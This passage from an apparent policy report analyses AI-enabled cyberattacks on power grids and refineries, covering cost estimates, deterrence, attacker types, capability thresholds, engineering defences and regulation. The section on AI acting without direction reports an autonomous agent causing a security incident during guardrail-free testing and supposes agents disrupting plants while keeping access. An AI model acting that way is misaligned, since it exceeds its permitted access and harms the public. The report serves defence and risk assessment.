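| Direct loss to businesses and households | $61 billion | $130 billion | $223 billion |
| Lost GDP over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |
| Direct loss per person-day | $173 | $173 | $173 |
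| Lost GDP per person-day | $691 | $724 | $796 |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. They show that Lloyd's and GovAI differ mainly in what they count. Lloyd's middle version has about 750 million person-days without power, close to GovAI's 700 million, and its direct loss of $130 billion is not far from GovAI's $100 billion. Lloyd's $544 billion figure is more than four times its direct loss because it also includes later effects on the wider economy, such as broken supply chains, lost confidence and businesses moving elsewhere.

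Those later effects depend on some strong assumptions. Lloyd's assumed that the affected areas would export nothing during the outage and that their consumption and labour productivity would fall by half. In the mildest version, 29.5 per cent of the US population loses power for an average of 3.78 days in a 91-day quarter, so the national fall in labour productivity is:

0.295 × 3.78 / 91 × 0.5 = 0.0061, or 0.61 per cent

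Lloyd's then added a drop in market confidence of 5, 10 or 20 per cent, depending on the version. There is little evidence on how much confidence would fall after an attack like this.

In the Lloyd's scenario, the length of the outage affects the cost most. The extreme version lasts 3.7 times as long as the mildest and costs 4.2 times as much. The outages last so long partly because power companies don't know what destroyed the generators and are afraid to reconnect the others. Colonial Pipeline stopped pumping for a similar reason. Finding the cause within a day might therefore prevent much of the loss, even if the attack succeeded.

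The scenario also shows how much an attacker might have to prepare. Well over a year passes between the first research and the blackout. The intruders get into more than 100 sites, but Lloyd's assumed that protective relays would defeat the attack at 57 per cent of the infected control rooms. The attack damages 50 generators, about 7 per cent of the region's large ones.

Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but placed it within the one-in-200-year events that insurers must be able to survive. A chance of one in 200 each year is about 5 per cent over a decade. No such attack has happened since 2015, but this is little evidence against the estimate. If the estimate were right, there would still be about a 95 per cent chance of 11 years without an attack.

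Neither study examines damage to refineries. Americans use roughly 375 million gallons of petrol a day, so a price rise of 50 cents a gallon would cost drivers about $190 million a day, or $10 billion in under eight weeks. Much of that money would go to other fuel producers, so the economy as a whole would lose less. A refinery outage on top of a week-long blackout would therefore probably have a lower direct cost than the blackout itself, unless the lack of fuel delayed the repairs.

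### Governments with the strongest hackers

A simple model of deterrence has an attack pay off only if:

chance of success × gain > chance of being identified × cost of retaliation

Suppose success is worth 10 units to the attacker and retaliation would do it 100 units of harm. Even if the attack is certain to work, it is worthwhile only if the chance of being identified is below 10 per cent.

According to GovAI, the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, so AI would not raise their chance of success much. Retired general Tim Haugh, who headed the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, said investigators had found Chinese access at hundreds of local utilities. One was a small water plant in Littleton, Massachusetts, according to Energy Central's *US Power-Demand Boom Poses Hard Choices for Utilities*. The number of utilities matches the number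 of targets van der Merwe thinks the largest attack would need. But many of them may be too small to matter to the wider grid, and access to a network does not guarantee control of the equipment.

CSIS notes that China's intrusions into US energy systems have not caused outages. Tudor (2025), of Idaho National Laboratory, told Congress that, according to US intelligence agencies, hostile states want to weaken American resolve and limit the country's options at a time of their choosing, which gives them a reason to keep the access for a crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations also considers attacks short of open war, such as attacks to discredit or distract a government.

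Fear of retaliation may limit the size of an attack as well as its likelihood. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models an attacker that wants to be able to black out a large part of the US grid during a crisis. The attacker aims to cause billions of dollars in losses, but not so much damage that the US would be certain to retaliate. In this scenario, about a million customers lose power. At $390 per customer per day, the outage would have to last more than five days to cost $2 billion.

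*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) both argue that AI could weaken deterrence by making attackers harder to identify. In the Lloyd's scenario, nobody identifies the attackers. However, investigators would examine a blackout affecting 100 million people far more thoroughly than an ordinary intrusion, and a government could retaliate without the proof that a court would need. A state that attacked to win concessions would also have to make clear that it was responsible.

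Deterrence is much weaker once a war has started, because the attacker is already suffering much of the harm that retaliation would bring. The chance of a $100 billion attack by a leading state therefore depends mostly on the chance of a major war.

### Weaker states

A state with fewer skilled hackers has more to gain from AI. It may also be more willing to act, especially if it is already in a conflict and has few other ways to hit back. The Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, a commentary in a conservative US outlet, argues that the threat of retaliation does not fully protect the US from states such as Iran. It reports that in August 2026 the US government authorised companies to hack back in some circumstances. This could make small attacks riskier for the attacker, but it might also increase the risk of hitting the wrong party.

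Reports and researchers have linked Iran to the attacks on the small British power plant and the American water systems. If they are right, Iran was willing to disrupt essential services in countries that could retaliate. The damage may have been limited because the attackers lacked skill or because they chose to avoid a stronger response. The forecast depends on which explanation is correct, because AI could make up for a lack of skill but would not change a decision to hold back.

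Ball (2025) told a House committee in December that no cyberattack had caused a "loss of load", meaning that customers lost power. He must have meant in North America, because cyberattacks have cut power in Ukraine. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) also reported in March that the US had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

### Criminals and terrorists

Criminals usually want money, and a huge blackout would be a poor way to get it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* models a criminal group with about ten members, resources of around $1 million and an average ransom target of about $1 million. Surnow's *Who Pays?* lists some larger payments, including $15 million by the casino company Caesars in 2023 and $19 million by a law firm in 2026. But even $19 million is less than a five-thousandth of $100 billion in damage, and criminals who caused that much damage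 would bear the full risk of a national manhunt.

Ransomware criminals could cause a serious outage without intending to, as the Colonial Pipeline attack showed. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the barriers that kept criminals from using AI, such as its cost and restricted access, are starting to fall. More ransomware attacks on energy companies would mean more shutdowns.

Terrorists may want the disruption itself. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that they may also fear retaliation less than states do, because they are harder to hold accountable. Their main constraint is ability, so AI could change the risk from them more than the risk from any leading state. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to run a widespread attack in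 February 2026. But the attacker reportedly relied on stolen passwords and on devices without a second login check. Keeping a region's power off for a week would be much harder than breaking into such devices.

### AI acting without direction

An AI system could unintentionally cause a blackout or disrupt a plant while pursuing some other goal, such as passing a test or keeping its access to a computer. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a security incident caused by an autonomous AI agent. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) explains that OpenAI later traced the incident to its own models, including an unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing the models' cyber capabilities without the usual guardrails.

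The threat of bombing or sanctions might not deter an AI agent, but it could still affect the company that runs the agent, as could lawsuits and regulation. The victim might also blame another government for what an agent did, especially during a crisis. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that difficulty in attributing attacks could increase the risk of war.

A runaway agent seems much more likely to cause a local outage than a $100 billion blackout. Keeping 100 million people without power takes sustained, coordinated effort, which most goals an agent might acquire by accident would not require. Shared software is the main exception, because one faulty or compromised system could affect many plants without any coordination.

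### Why sceptics expect short outages

Sceptics point out that governments have had decades to turn hacking into a decisive weapon and have not managed it. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues review this argument in *The End of the Gray Zone?* (2026), then explain why they think AI will undermine it. They say cyberattacks have been useful in war only when the attacker was already much stronger than its opponent, and even then only to support the main operation. Russia's cyberattacks at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine were limited in scale, and Ukraine recovered quickly.

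The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer offers an explanation he calls the "subversive trilemma". An attacker wants speed, intensity and control, but improving one usually makes the others worse. The attacker works secretly inside someone else's systems. Moving fast leaves less time to study them, so the attack is more likely to fail or have unintended effects. Causing more damage means reaching more equipment, which takes longer and gives the defenders more chances to notice. Keeping tight control takes careful preparation and often limits the attack to a few well-understood targets.

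The attacks on Ukraine's grid fit this pattern reasonably well. The hackers who caused the 2022 outage had been in the network for about four months. The 2016 attack was more ambitious, but it went wrong and the outage lasted little more than an hour.

Cyberattacks are also often reversible and hard to repeat. If a company changes its software or settings, an intruder may lose access that took months to gain. An attacker who reveals a hacking method to frighten an opponent gives the opponent a chance to block it, so hacking tools that depend on secrecy make poor deterrents.

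In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) also questions the worst-case assumption that a cyberattack would leave a society in darkness and cause civil unrest. He notes that this has never happened and that a great deal would have to go wrong for such an attack to succeed even partly. Lloyd's, by contrast, imagined looting and general social unrest by the second week.

A complete grid collapse is hard to cause, even with missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (2024) describes how, in October 2022, Russia intensified its campaign to destroy the country's electricity infrastructure. Ukraine had to ration power but kept critical services running. Hackers who cause no physical damage seem unlikely to do better against a well-staffed grid.

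The best evidence against the sceptics comes from Iran. Bahrami and colleagues describe an attack in October 2021 that disabled about 80 per cent of Iran's more than 4,300 filling stations, which they attribute to Israel. In December 2023, after Iran had spent two years with the chance to improve its defences, another attack disabled about 70 per cent of them. In 2022, hackers also caused a spill of molten steel at an Iranian steel mill, apparently after checking security cameras to make sure nobody was in danger. Each of these attacks was large, controlled or repeatable, or some combination of the three. But a highly capable state carried them out, and the filling stations depended on shared payment systems, whereas a grid has many operators and kinds of equipment.

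### Which limits AI loosens

Bahrami and colleagues argue that the limits on cyberattacks come largely from the limits of the people who carry them out. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security products or services, so they have a commercial interest in that view, but the argument is convincing for some of the limits.

AI has most clearly eased the shortage of skilled people. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls skilled labour the main constraint on the number of attacks and argues that frontier AI is removing it. AI also speeds up the work. Surnow reports that the time between a software flaw's public disclosure and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. In Maschmeyer's terms, an attacker can now move quickly while giving up less control, because AI can study the target and adjust the tools in the time available.

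AI could also help intruders keep their access. An agent could watch for network changes and find a new way in when an old one closed, but the extra activity would give defenders more to notice. Bahrami and colleagues leave open whether AI breaks the trilemma or only eases the trade-offs.

They are less convincing when they argue that AI could make reversible damage last. Their idea is to compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery: if an attacker can disable equipment faster than crews can restore it, the outage continues. The average number of sites out of action is:

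sites out = successful attacks per day × days needed to restore each site

The 2015 attack in Ukraine disabled about 30 substations for up to six hours. If each substation were restored in six hours, keeping 30 out of action for a week would take 120 successful attacks a day, or 840 in total. AI could make that many attempts feasible. But the Ukrainian crews closed the breakers by hand, and an operator can disconnect remote control while its network is unsafe. The intruder then cannot open the breakers again over the network, however many AI agents it has.

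To make an outage last, an attacker has to damage equipment, prevent crews from restoring power by hand, or make operators afraid to restart. AI might help with all three, especially if it can supply engineering knowledge. It would not make the grid's response predictable or reduce the time needed to gather people and weapons for a combined cyber and physical attack.

Defenders can use AI too. In the final of a US government competition in 2025, AI systems found 86 per cent of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and fixed 68 per cent of them. Bahrami and colleagues still expect attackers to benefit more for now, partly because defenders must complete procurement and compliance checks before using a new tool. Delay is a particular problem in plants, where installing a fix may require a shutdown.

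A more decentralised grid could also help defenders. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) argues that spreading generation, batteries and control systems across the country greatly increases the number of targets an attacker must disrupt. The benefit shrinks if a few companies control many of those devices through the same software.

### Why a $10 billion threshold may be more useful

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger precautions. A threshold is useful if crossing it reveals a danger that other tests would miss and that the precautions could reduce. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion grid attack is a poor threshold by this standard and should not trigger costly precautions designed for it alone.

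A small group of less skilled attackers would need extraordinarily capable AI to coordinate attacks on hundreds of sites. Such a model would probably create more serious risks in other areas, so developers should already have acted because of those risks. Leading states may already be able to carry out such attacks. It is unclear how better AI would change the risk from them, because they are restrained mainly by the fear of retaliation or escalation.

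GovAI considers $10 billion attacks qualitatively easier and thinks they may be a more useful threshold. At $143 per person-day without power, such an attack would need to cause about 70 million person-days of outage, for instance by cutting power to 10 million people for a week. That is still about 500 times the size of the 2015 attack in Ukraine, but similar to the accidental North American blackout of 2003. It is also closer to the damage a state might risk causing in a crisis while hoping to avoid retaliation.

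The AI results since July mostly strengthen this argument. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded cheaply and consistently in the Zero Energy test, which suggests that an attacker could try to break into many office networks without a team of experts for each one. That would ease one part of the coordination problem that van der Merwe described. But the test did not measure the separate skills of choosing targets that would bring down a grid and keeping them out of action.

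A smaller attack is also easier to hide, because each extra site adds another chance of discovery. Better AI could therefore make a $10 billion attack practical while a $100 billion attack remained out of reach for most groups. A vulnerability shared by many sites could quickly narrow that gap and weaken GovAI's reason for setting aside the larger scenario.

Smaller attacks may also deserve more attention because they are likely to be more frequent. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, report that AI's supporters and fiercest critics agree that cyber disruptions will become a way of life. If a $10 billion attack had a 2 per cent chance of happening each year and a $100 billion attack had a 0.1 per cent chance, the expected annual cost would be $200 million for the smaller attack and $100 million for the larger one. These probabilities are illustrative because nobody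 has good estimates of the real ones.

The size of outage that meets a dollar threshold also depends heavily on which losses economists count. Based on the five-year GDP losses in the mildest Lloyd's scenario, an outage would reach $10 billion at about 14 million person-days, a fifth of the size implied by GovAI's figures. AI developers could avoid this problem by also stating the size of the outage, such as 10 million people without power for a week.

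## Preventing an intrusion from causing physical damage

A company with thousands of digital devices cannot make all of them secure, so it has to decide which matter most. It can start by listing the events that must never happen and finding the equipment that could cause them, then remove or limit digital access to that equipment.

### Starting with the damage

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory (INL) turned this idea into a method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) traces the method to a $300,000 project in 2016. By then the laboratory's researchers had concluded that nobody could patch every vulnerability in the country's energy systems.

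The method has four phases, which Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, and companion documents set out:

1. Choose the events with the gravest consequences.
2. Map the equipment, people and suppliers involved in each event.
3. Work out what an attacker would need to know and reach.
4. Make the event impossible to cause through a computer or, failing that, make it harder to cause, easier to detect or quicker to recover from.

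The team assumes that the attacker is already inside the network, has every password, understands the process and can afford the necessary tools. The method therefore suits a period of fast progress in AI. Tests such as PLCBench leave it unclear how much access and engineering knowledge AI can supply, but a safeguard that holds against an attacker who has both will still hold when a better model comes out.

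The method gives little weight to likelihood, so a company cannot use it to decide whether to spend its next million on preventing a very rare explosion or on defending against ransomware that might well hit it next year.

Oberhaus describes a natural gas company that wanted to know how an attacker could cut off enough gas to affect power plants. The team examined thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. INL has carried out more than 35 such projects with large utilities and military sites, but the US has thousands of utilities. INL published this account of its own method, and the account does not measure how much the projects reduced risk.

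Krejsa and Benich (2026), in *Securing the Bulk-Power System While Advancing Speed and Affordability*, suggest a quick way to decide which parts of the grid to check most closely. Transformer cores, battery cells and power lines cannot receive instructions, so they need only ordinary quality checks. Sensors and meters contain electronics, but a trusted control system can limit what they do. The software and connections that control equipment should get the closest scrutiny.

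### A fictional refinery

Suppose a refinery decides it cannot accept a death or the loss of more than two weeks' production. Its engineers list events that could hurt someone or disrupt operations, including accidents that have happened elsewhere, and strike out any that nobody could cause through a computer. They score each remaining event 0 (none), 1, 3 or 5 (high) on six criteria that Freeman and colleagues suggest. The scores here are illustrative and carry equal weight.

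| Event | Supply lost | Duration | Number of systems hit | Danger to people | Doubt about restored systems | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A petrol tank overflows and ignites | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 22 |
| The main compressor destroys itself | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Every control-room computer fails | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Truck loading stops for two days | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

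A two-day stop in truck loading meets neither threshold, so the refinery leaves it to its ordinary security programme and continues assessing the other three.

In the second phase, the engineers trace how the tank fills. A pump sends in petrol, a gauge measures the level, and a controller stops the pump when the tank is full. Operators see the level on the same system that runs the pump. The gauge's manufacturer can also connect to it remotely for maintenance, and the refinery has never checked how secure that connection is, which INL calls "unverified trust".

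In the third phase, they look for a step that every attack would need. An intruder might falsify the gauge reading, alter the controller's program or silence the alarm, but the tank cannot overflow unless the pump keeps running. The refinery can therefore block all of these attacks at the pump.

Freeman and colleagues use a similar tank to explain the fourth phase. They add a float switch that cuts the pump's power when the liquid lifts it. The switch isn't connected to the controller or the network, so an intruder cannot overfill the tank by computer alone. INL calls such a measure a protection, as distinct from a mitigation, which only makes the attack harder or reduces the harm.

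A second alarm, for example, would be a mitigation. If the tank is 20 metres across and the pump delivers 600 cubic metres an hour, the level rises at:

600 / (π × 10²) = 1.9 metres an hour

An alarm half a metre below the tank's rim gives staff about 16 minutes to notice it, decide it is real and stop the pump before the tank overflows. A float switch at the same height stops the pump without anyone having to respond.

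Float switches can fail too. In December 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold it in its working position. The tank overflowed, and the resulting explosion injured 43 people. The fictional refinery therefore has to test its switch regularly. It also has to check what happens upstream when the pump stops, because the unit that makes the petrol will have nowhere to send it.

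The compressor can have a mechanical trip that stops it when it spins too fast. The control-room computers have no equivalent, so the refinery can only reduce the risk to them, for example by separating them from the office network and keeping clean copies of their software offline.

### What each measure stops

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Taking controllers off the internet | Strangers who find them by scanning | Intruders who come through the office network or a contractor |
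| Separating networks | Spread from an infected office computer | Misuse of the connections that remain |
| One-way links | Commands coming in over the link | Infected laptops and memory sticks |
| Controlled remote access | Direct connections at any hour | A contractor whose own computer is compromised |
| Physical key switch | Remote changes to a controller's program | Changes to values such as set points |
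| Independent safety system | Harm from faulty or hijacked ordinary controls | An intruder who reaches the safety system too |
| Hardwired limit | Dangerous commands from any computer | Mechanical failure, or someone on site |

The first measure, taking industrial devices off the public internet, is usually the cheapest. In spring 2026, scans found nearly 3,900 exposed industrial devices in the US, according to VPN Central's *Nearly 3,900 US industrial devices exposed as Iranian-linked hackers target Rockwell PLCs* (2026). A company may not know that it has an exposed device, because a contractor may have installed a cellular modem years ago. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from six other countries, advises companies to keep scanning all their internet addresses, including unused ones. Where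 remote access is essential, CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) recommends moving the equipment to a private network connection.

NCSC recommends separating the office and plant networks with a buffer network. The plant sends a copy of its production data to the buffer, where office staff can consult it. Contractors connect to a gateway in the buffer, which verifies their identity, then relays and records the session. The plant can also leave the connection off until someone needs it. If a contractor works four hours a month, this cuts the time the connection is open from about 730 hours a month to 4.

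A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. In a common design, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a light detector, so no software error can reverse the flow. A diode suits a plant that only needs to send readings out, but operators cannot use that link to control anything remotely. The NCSC warns against restoring two-way traffic by adding a second diode in the opposite direction with only software to check what comes in.

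Some controllers have a physical key switch. When the switch is set to "run", nobody can change the program remotely, so an intruder would need someone at the controller. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) recommends keeping the switch in this position except during updates. Staff should check the program before turning the key, because the switch also prevents anyone from remotely replacing a malicious program.

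The FBI advisory, which the bureau and its partner agencies updated in July, also shows why limits should be independent of the controller. At one US site, intruders left most of a controller's program working but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. Intruders also disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so systems could become unsafe without operators knowing. They could have tampered in the same way with any limit written into the same controller, but not with a float switch or relief valve.

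### Flaws that wait for the next shutdown

Office computers often install security updates overnight, but a refinery may have to stop a unit to update its controllers, and its engineers must first confirm that the update will not upset the process. Attackers now exploit some flaws within days of disclosure. If a refinery can update a unit's controllers only during a maintenance stop every four years, a flaw disclosed at a random time will remain unfixed for two years on average.

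US grid rules allow for this difficulty by giving utilities 35 days to assess a new security patch for their more important systems, then another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk in the meantime. The FBI and its partners advise using planned downtime for most patches, but say that flaws attackers are already exploiting may need fixing sooner.

AI makes the wait to install patches more dangerous because it finds more flaws and helps attackers use them. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that a patch can give attackers clues about the flaw it fixes. AI can analyze patches quickly, so publishing a fix may increase the danger to plants that cannot yet install it.

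Rarity also protects equipment less than it used to. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that there might be only 12 copies of a particular system in the world, so attackers once had little reason to spend weeks studying it. With a language model, he put the effort now at "$3 and three minutes." He was speaking figuratively, but PLCBench also suggests that unfamiliar equipment is becoming a weaker obstacle.

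Faster patching alone will not solve this. If suppliers announce 25 relevant flaws a year, a plant that shuts down every four years will have up to 100 unpatched flaws by the next shutdown, or up to 300 if AI triples the rate of discovery. Only a few are likely to give an attacker a path to the tank, the compressor or the control-room computers, and those could justify shutting down early.

Some equipment will never get a patch because its manufacturer no longer supports it. NCSC advises treating it as untrusted, which means the plant should not rely on it for any security function. The plant should isolate it on its own small network behind an up-to-date gateway, which NCSC regards as a temporary measure, and set a date for replacing it.

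John Strand, who owns a security testing company, thinks such advice underestimates the problem. In *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026), he responds to 18 recommendations that an industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, made in a November report. He calls them good advice that companies needed 15 or 20 years ago, and argues that some old systems cannot even be isolated without serious operational problems.

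If so, a hardwired limit may be the best remaining option. The old controller stays vulnerable, but the float switch limits what anyone can do with it.

### Monitoring inside the plant network

A firewall at the edge of the plant network cannot detect what an intruder does after getting past it. Monitoring equipment inside the network checks a copy of the traffic for anything unusual, so it does not sit in the path of commands. Unusual traffic is easier to spot than in an office network because controllers exchange much the same messages all day. A new computer sending messages to a controller stands out, as does a command to change the controller's program.

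Maintenance makes attacks harder to recognize because it produces the same signs. At the smaller Polish heat and power plant, staff thought the attack was a contractor's mistake. NCSC advises checking that maintenance work is genuine and re-enabling any alerts that staff turned off for it. Any use of an emergency account that bypasses normal security should set off the most urgent alarm.

Early detection may have prevented an attack on one Ukrainian power company. According to Freeman and colleagues, the company found intruders in its office network months before the December 2015 outage and tried to remove them. It did not fully succeed, but the intruders may have decided that continuing was too much trouble. None of the companies that lost power had detected anything in advance. One company is slim evidence, but the case fits the record of attackers choosing easy targets.

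Defenders have begun to use AI for this work and for finding flaws. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US Department of Energy officials say AI is helping them find grid vulnerabilities and model how critical systems depend on one another. Security companies have had little reason to design protection for a system with only 12 copies, but Wieczorek expects AI agents to make that affordable.

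There are few measurements of how well AI defends working plants. The best figures come from the 2025 US government competition, whose entrants found and fixed flaws in software code, but installing a fix in a refinery takes much longer than writing it. Dragos' comparison of ransomware recovery times covers monitoring in general and does not isolate the effect of AI. A plant that buys an AI monitoring product should therefore test it on its own network traffic and count both the intrusions it catches and its false alarms.

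### Walls, cameras and drones

Network defences do not protect substations from gunfire. Many substations are unstaffed and have only a wire fence, which keeps people out but does not stop bullets. After the 2013 shooting at Metcalf, utilities began to build solid walls around some important sites. These walls hide the transformers from view and stop some gunfire. Walls between transformers can also keep a fire from spreading.

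Cameras, motion sensors and gunshot detectors help only if someone responds. In August 2014, thieves cut through the fence at Metcalf and stole construction equipment, even though the owner had increased security. At a remote site, police may be half an hour away, so physical barriers have to delay the intruder for at least that long. Locks and alarms on equipment cabinets matter too, because anyone who can open a cabinet can turn the key switch.

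Companies can detect drones with radar, cameras, microphones and receivers that pick up the radio link to a pilot, but the receivers cannot detect a drone that flies a stored route without one. Warning times are short. A drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 3 kilometres in 108 seconds, which may be enough time for workers to take shelter but not to empty a refinery unit. US law generally bars private companies from jamming drones or shooting them down, so they have to rely on the authorities or on barriers.

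Ukraine has surrounded transformers with stone-filled baskets and built concrete shelters over some of them. These barriers work best for compact equipment. A refinery's columns and furnaces are tall and spread out, so enclosing them all would be hard. Some Russian refineries have put up netting, but drones have continued to shut refineries down. A refinery can still protect the few items that would take longest to replace, and keep vehicles and flammable stores away from them.

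### Binding rules

Most of the advice above is voluntary. The binding rules cover some companies thoroughly and others hardly at all.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Main duties | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC reliability standards | Owners and operators of the main US grid | Control access, assess patches, monitor networks, protect the most critical substations | Local distribution; lighter duties for smaller sites |
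| TSA pipeline directives | Pipelines that TSA designates as critical | Separate OT from IT, control access, monitor, report incidents | Refineries themselves |
| US Coast Guard cybersecurity rule | Ports and regulated waterfront sites, including many refineries with docks | Appoint a cybersecurity officer, train staff, write a plan | Inland refineries |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Mainly medium and large companies in essential sectors, including electricity and oil refining | Manage cyber risks, report serious incidents | Many small sites; countries apply it differently |

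The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Fines for violations can exceed $1 million a day. NERC sorts computer systems by how much harm their loss could cause. A power plant's systems normally fall in the lowest category unless the plant has at least 1,500 megawatts of capacity. The ten 500-megawatt plants in the earlier AI example could therefore each face only the lightest rules, although together they supply 5,000 megawatts.

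FERC (2026) has begun to deal with this problem by approving a stronger standard for such sites, because a coordinated attack on many of them could do far more harm than the loss of any one. Utilities must check the identity of remote users and protect their login details. The order took effect in May, but utilities have longer to comply.

Network monitoring requirements are stricter for more important systems. FERC asked for a monitoring standard in January 2023 and approved it in June 2025. Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems* reports that the standard covers all high-impact systems and the medium-impact systems accessible from outside their security perimeter. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) reports that FERC approved a broader version in August 2026. Low-impact sites, where a mass attack might begin,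 are still exempt.

A separate NERC standard on physical security requires grid owners to identify the substations whose loss could cause a cascading failure, have an independent party check the list, and write a protection plan for each substation. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for days. The standard is not meant for substations like these. FERC asked NERC whether to widen the standard, and in 2023 NERC advised against doing so.

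After the Colonial shutdown, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued directives requiring pipeline operators to separate their networks well enough for the pipeline to keep running safely when the office network is compromised. Colonial could not be sure that its pipeline would. TSA has to keep renewing the directives, but it proposed a permanent rule in November 2024.

American refineries have no equivalent of the NERC standards. Federal safety rules from the 1990s require them to analyse process hazards but do not set cybersecurity requirements. The Coast Guard rule took effect in July 2025 and gives waterfront sites until July 2027 to submit cybersecurity plans. An inland refinery, where a loss of control can also kill people, may have no federal cybersecurity rule written for its process controls.

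European refineries are better covered because NIS2 names oil refining. Companies must give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours, and the maximum fine for the most important companies is at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small wind and solar farms like those attacked in Poland may not be covered if their owners fall below the size limit. A companion directive covers physical threats.

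### Why stronger rules have stalled

Responsibility in the US is divided. FERC oversees the main grid, while states regulate local distribution. TSA covers pipelines, and several agencies each oversee part of a refinery's operations. Regulated utilities can ask to recover security costs from customers, but a refinery that spends money on security competes with others that may not have.

Some attempts to require better security have been reversed or delayed. The EPA told states in March 2023 to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water industry groups sued. In July 2023 Congress let the legal authority expire for a programme that set security standards at high-risk chemical sites. EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned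 19 of the 27 that they had not finished.

Even uncontroversial rules take years. NERC asked FERC in July 2024 to approve standards that let utilities run several virtual computers on one machine. FERC approved them in March 2026, and they take effect in April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). If AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months held over those 45 months, the length of cyber task that AI could complete would double nine times.

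Some of the delay is justified. Strand's complaint about advice written without knowledge of old plants applies even more to binding rules, because a rule that forces a badly timed update could stop a unit. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring a result instead of a particular technology. For example, a rule might require that no one be able to overfill a petrol tank through a computer, and let the refinery choose between a float switch and something else. Inspectors could test the result on site, and regulators would not need to rewrite the rule each time AI improved.

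## Keeping supply going and restoring it

Even a well-protected company can lose its control computers, so it needs a way to operate without them and a plan for restoring them.

### Running by hand

When a utility loses remote control, crews open and close breakers at the substations while the control room directs them by phone or radio. They need keys, accurate paper diagrams, portable meters, fuelled vehicles and recent practice. Relays still disconnect faulty lines automatically, and each power plant's own controls still respond to changes in frequency.

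The number of trained staff limits how long this can last. Suppose 30 substations each need one person at all times. Covering them in two 12-hour shifts takes 60 people working every day. If each person works 40 hours a week, each substation needs 168 / 40 = 4.2 people, so all 30 need 126. A utility with 60 qualified people could therefore manage for several days but not several weeks.

Refineries are harder to run by hand because their control loops adjust valves continuously. If a unit has 300 loops and one operator can look after ten valves, manual control would take 30 operators per shift. For most refinery units, manual control is therefore a way to shut down safely rather than to keep producing.

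Few companies expect to run for long without their control systems. The IT Nerd reports that only 15 per cent of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The article does not give the survey's year or sample size. SANS Institute (2025) surveyed more than 330 industrial security professionals, so if the figure comes from that survey, about 50 people said this. Some of the other respondents' organisations may be able to keep running at reduced output.

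Having a plan is more common. In 2023, 56 per cent of respondents to a SANS Institute survey had a documented plan for reduced or manual running and had practised it. The SANS Institute's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* found that companies contained 60 per cent of incidents within 48 hours, but nearly 20 per cent took more than a month to fix. Only 40 per cent of the incidents disrupted operations, so many of the long repairs may have taken place while the plant was running normally.

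### Restarting a dead grid

If a neighbouring grid still has power, operators can use it to restart their own, as Spain did in 2025 with help from France and Morocco. Otherwise they need a black start, which has four main steps.

First, operators start generators that need no outside power, such as diesel units, some gas turbines and many hydroelectric plants. Gary Seifert, an engineer quoted in *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018), says any generator bigger than 30 or 40 megawatts (MW) needs a smaller one to start it, although large hydroelectric plants can be an exception. A 200 MW steam plant might need 12 MW for its pumps and fans before it can generate electricity.

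Second, operators energise a "cranking path", a chain of lines and substations from the first generator to the next power plant. They energise it in short sections because lines carrying little power raise the voltage, and a small generator can absorb only so much reactive power.

Third, they reconnect customers in small blocks, which also gives the generators a steady load. A common rule of thumb limits each block to 5 per cent of the generating capacity running. With an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency formula gives an initial fall of:

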